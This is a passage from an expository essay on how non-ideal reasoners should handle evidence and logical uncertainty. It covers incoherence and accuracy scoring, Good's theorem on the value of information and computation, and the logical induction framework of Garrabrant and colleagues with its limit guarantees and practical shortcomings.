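The ideal standard better describes what the evidence supports. An agent that later receives the seed discovers that the string had been strong evidence for the generator all along. Dogramaci cites the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield's distinction between what the evidence supports and what a person is required to believe, which allows for both judgements. The distinction also fits the Mercury case, where the anomaly supported general relativity before the calculation, but physicists who had not done the calculation were right not to treat it as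 grounds for confidence in the theory.

Carr objects that no principle determines which limits a capacity-relative standard should allow for. We usually excuse limited memory and slow calculation but not bias or overconfidence, although all four are widespread and people can improve on them. The objection also applies to computation. An agent that already has most of the seed might find the rest in two weeks, so whether it ought to know the source depends on how long it has. Stating a time limit, as the definition of time-bounded entropy does, makes the standard precise. Somebody still has to choose the limit, but the choice is not arbitrary for an agent with a real deadline.

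### Whether moving closer to the ideal helps

An unreachable ideal could still be useful if every step towards it were an improvement. *Unsettled Thoughts* (Staffel 2019) shows that some steps are, because with a suitable measure of distance, reducing the incoherence of a person's degrees of belief makes them more accurate in every possible world.

Suppose someone gives rain a probability of 0.8 and no rain a probability of 0.4, though the two should add up to 1. We can score each pair of probabilities by giving the true claim a value of 1 and the false one a value of 0, then adding the squared differences between the probabilities and these values. Lower scores are better.

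| Rain | No rain | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.185 | 0.985 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.180 | 0.980 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 1.280 |

If a person's probabilities for rain and for dry weather add up to more than 1, lowering both equally until they add up to 1 improves the person's accuracy score whether or not it rains. Lowering them only part of the way also improves it. Lowering only the probability of dry weather can make the beliefs coherent too, but the score gets worse if it stays dry. Only some ways of making the probabilities coherent therefore guarantee a better score.

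Correcting one error can also move an agent further from the ideal conclusion if that error was cancelling another. Suppose two newspapers report the same study, which provides 4 bits of evidence for a hypothesis. A reader mistakenly treats the reports as independent, but also gives each one half the weight it deserves. The reader therefore counts 2 bits for each report and reaches the correct total of 4, which multiplies the odds by 16. Correcting only the weight raises the total to 8 bits, which multiplies the odds by 256. Correcting only the double counting lowers the total to 2 bits, which multiplies the odds by 4.

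Staffel (2017), in *Should I Pretend I'm Perfect?*, similarly concludes that following the ideal rules for forming new beliefs does not always give non-ideal agents the best outcome. Some good rules for bounded agents would be pointless for an ideal one. Schwarz, in *DiPaolo on second best epistemology*, gives the example of dividing a restaurant bill. An agent that never makes mistakes would waste time checking the result, but a fallible person should sometimes check it.

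Carr describes someone who infers Lagrange's theorem, that every whole number is the sum of four squares, in a single step from the axioms of arithmetic. The inference is valid, and an ideal reasoner could make it, but we would normally call it a lucky guess. Drawing on Dogramaci's earlier work, Carr suggests that communities allow only a manageable set of inferences so that their members can trust one another's conclusions. On this view, the ideal is the best possible state, but convention partly determines how we rank the states below it.

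The newspaper case is the more serious problem for anyone who uses the ideal as a guide, because it doesn't depend on convention. The reader couldn't tell whether correcting one error would help without knowing about both or having an independent check on the total.

### Good's theorem and the cost of thinking

An ideal agent never has to worry that free evidence will lead to a worse choice on average. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof of this in 1967. Suppose the agent can choose an option a either now or after an observation e. Let V(a | e) be the expected value of a given e. If the agent waits, the expected value of its choice is

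Σ P(e) max_a V(a | e)

and if it chooses now, the expected value is

max_a Σ P(e) V(a | e)

The expected value of choosing after an observation is never lower than the expected value of choosing before it. After any observation, the agent can still take the option that looked best before, and it switches only if another option now has a higher expected value. The proof assumes that the agent updates by Bayes' rule and that waiting doesn't change the options or their outcomes.

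Suppose that a company can drill a well that has a 30 percent chance of striking oil. Success earns $100,000 and failure loses $50,000, so drilling now has an expected value of −$5,000, and the company should decline. A free survey gives a positive result 80 percent of the time if there is oil and 20 percent of the time if there isn't. The company drills only after a positive result, which raises the expected value of its choice from zero to

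0.3 × 0.8 × $100,000 − 0.7 × 0.2 × $50,000 = $17,000

Good's theorem accounts only for the cost of getting evidence, but a bounded agent must also process it. If interpreting the survey costs $20,000, the company should not read the survey even if it is free. Errors in interpretation can also make using the survey worse than ignoring it. Suppose the company's analyst interprets the survey no more accurately than a coin toss, without realising it. The company then drills half the time whether or not there is oil, and its expected value falls to −$2,500.

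Calculations have a value of the same kind. If someone offers $10 for naming a remote digit of π, a guess is worth $1 on average, so calculating the digit is worthwhile only if it costs less than $9. Calculation has no value to a logically omniscient agent, because it already knows the answer. Garrabrant and colleagues note that Leonard Savage asked in 1967 for an extension of probability theory that would include the cost of thinking. Good later called maximising expected value after allowing for this cost "type II rationality". Estimating whether a calculation is worth doing also takes time, so at some point the agent has to rely on a rule that it does not evaluate afresh.

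### Logical induction

To decide whether a calculation is worth doing, an agent needs a probability for each possible result. Hacking's rules give little guidance on this because they apply only to logical facts that the agent already knows or could easily find out. Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a standard for these probabilities that an algorithm can meet. They called it logical induction and described it as a Solomonoff-style approach to logical uncertainty.

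"Logical Induction" interprets probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 0.75.

1. A deductive process provides a growing list of proven sentences. On day n it might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
2. A market is a computable sequence of prices. On each day n it gives every sentence φ a price P_n(φ) between 0 and 1.
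3. A trader specifies, for each day, how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, as a continuous function of the prices so far. It is efficiently computable if the time needed to work out the strategy for day n is at most some polynomial in n.
4. The trader's holdings have a value in each plausible world. A plausible world on day n is an assignment of true or false to every sentence that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything proven by that day.

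A trader exploits the market if it risks only a limited loss but can make unlimited profits, measured by its net worth over all days and all plausible worlds. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

Suppose "1 + 1 = 2" is priced at 90 cents, "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents, and Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 98 cents. A trader buys four shares of the first sentence, sells three of the second, and sells one of the conjecture, at a net cost of $2.47. Once the deductive process has settled the first two sentences, the trader's profit is $1.53 in worlds where the conjecture is false and 53 cents where it is true. This single trade doesn't exploit the market. But if "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share every day, risking 50 cents a day until the proof appeared and then gaining 50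 cents a day without limit.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose the process proves "φ or ψ" but never proves or disproves either sentence alone. A trader who buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents pays $5 for holdings worth at least $10 in every plausible world. Prices must therefore be consistent with the logical relations between sentences as well as with individual proofs.

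A trader's orders have to vary continuously with prices because some sentences refer to the market itself. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader who could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any other price would profit at every price. A continuous strategy that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do neither at some price in between. Garrabrant and colleagues use this fact to construct a logical inductor. Their algorithm combines the traders into one, including more of them each day, and searches for prices at which the combined trader has almost nothing to gain.

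### What logical induction guarantees in the limit

The price of every sentence converges. If a sentence's price fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy a share each time it was low and sell each time it was high, gaining at least 20 cents per cycle and never risking more than 40 cents. (The full proof uses a trader with a continuous strategy.) Similar arguments show that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. The limiting price of every theorem is $1, and if φ implies ψ, the limiting price of ψ is at least that of φ.

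Logical inductors also learn patterns before they can prove the individual cases. Suppose a program always prints 0, 1 or 2 but runs for an extremely long time, and the theory can't prove that it always prints one of these. For each n, the sentence "on input n, the program prints 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down but very slow to prove. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price of the nth such sentence on day n tends to 1. If it fell below 0.9 infinitely often, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, profit by at least 10 cents, and repeat. This works however long the proofs take, because the definition of exploitation sets no limit on waiting.

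When no efficient pattern exists, the prices match the frequencies. If the digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" on day n tends to 10 cents. As with pseudorandom generators, the standard is what efficient methods can detect. An agent that follows these prices has the right degree of uncertainty about digits that an omniscient reasoner already knows.

The limiting prices can also be used for ordinary induction. If the language contains sentences about observations, and the theory leaves those sentences open, the limiting prices dominate the universal prior. This is consistent with Putnam's argument because the limit is not computable, although each day's price is.

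A logical inductor lacks one guarantee that the ideal predictor has. If a source prints only zeros, the ideal predictor's confidence that the whole sequence is zeros tends to one. A logical inductor may never become certain of a general claim in arithmetic, even if every individual case is proved. If its theory can neither prove nor refute a sentence, the probability it assigns to that sentence converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, even if the sentence is a true generalisation. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can avoid this while also being coherent in the limit.

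### Why it promises little at a given time

All these results concern what happens eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the known bounds on the speed of convergence are poor and call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". They also show that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days. Somebody could set every price to 50 cents for the first billion days without violating the criterion, because traders can make only limited profits in a limited time.

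The algorithm also doesn't select which questions to work on, so it doesn't address Savage and Good's concern about the time and effort that thinking takes. It doesn't settle the problem of old evidence either. Before anyone did the calculation, a market could price the claim that Einstein's equations yield 43 arcseconds, and that price would express the kind of uncertainty that Garber's answer requires. But Garrabrant and colleagues describe old evidence as "interesting but unclear", and no limit theorem determines what the price should have been in October 1915.

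*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) restated the criterion more briefly. Philosophers continued to look for rules that apply at a particular time. Robbie Williams, for example, proposed replacing logical possibilities with whatever might be true from the person's own point of view. Dogramaci objected that this rules out nothing, because any apparent inconsistency could just mean that the person regards more things as possible. Williams replied that other facts about people, such as the logic they accept, could limit what counts as possible for them. Dogramaci answered that someone who accepts classical logic and the axioms of arithmetic would then still have to be confident of Fermat's theorem.

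*Bayesianism for Non-ideal Agents* (2020) describes this as a general difficulty. Some proposals only replace logical omniscience with another unrealistic demand, while others require no logical competence at all. Logical induction escapes the difficulty in the limit, where a computable algorithm produces coherent prices. But it rules out almost nothing for a person who has to decide by Friday, since any price on that day is compatible with the logical induction criterion.
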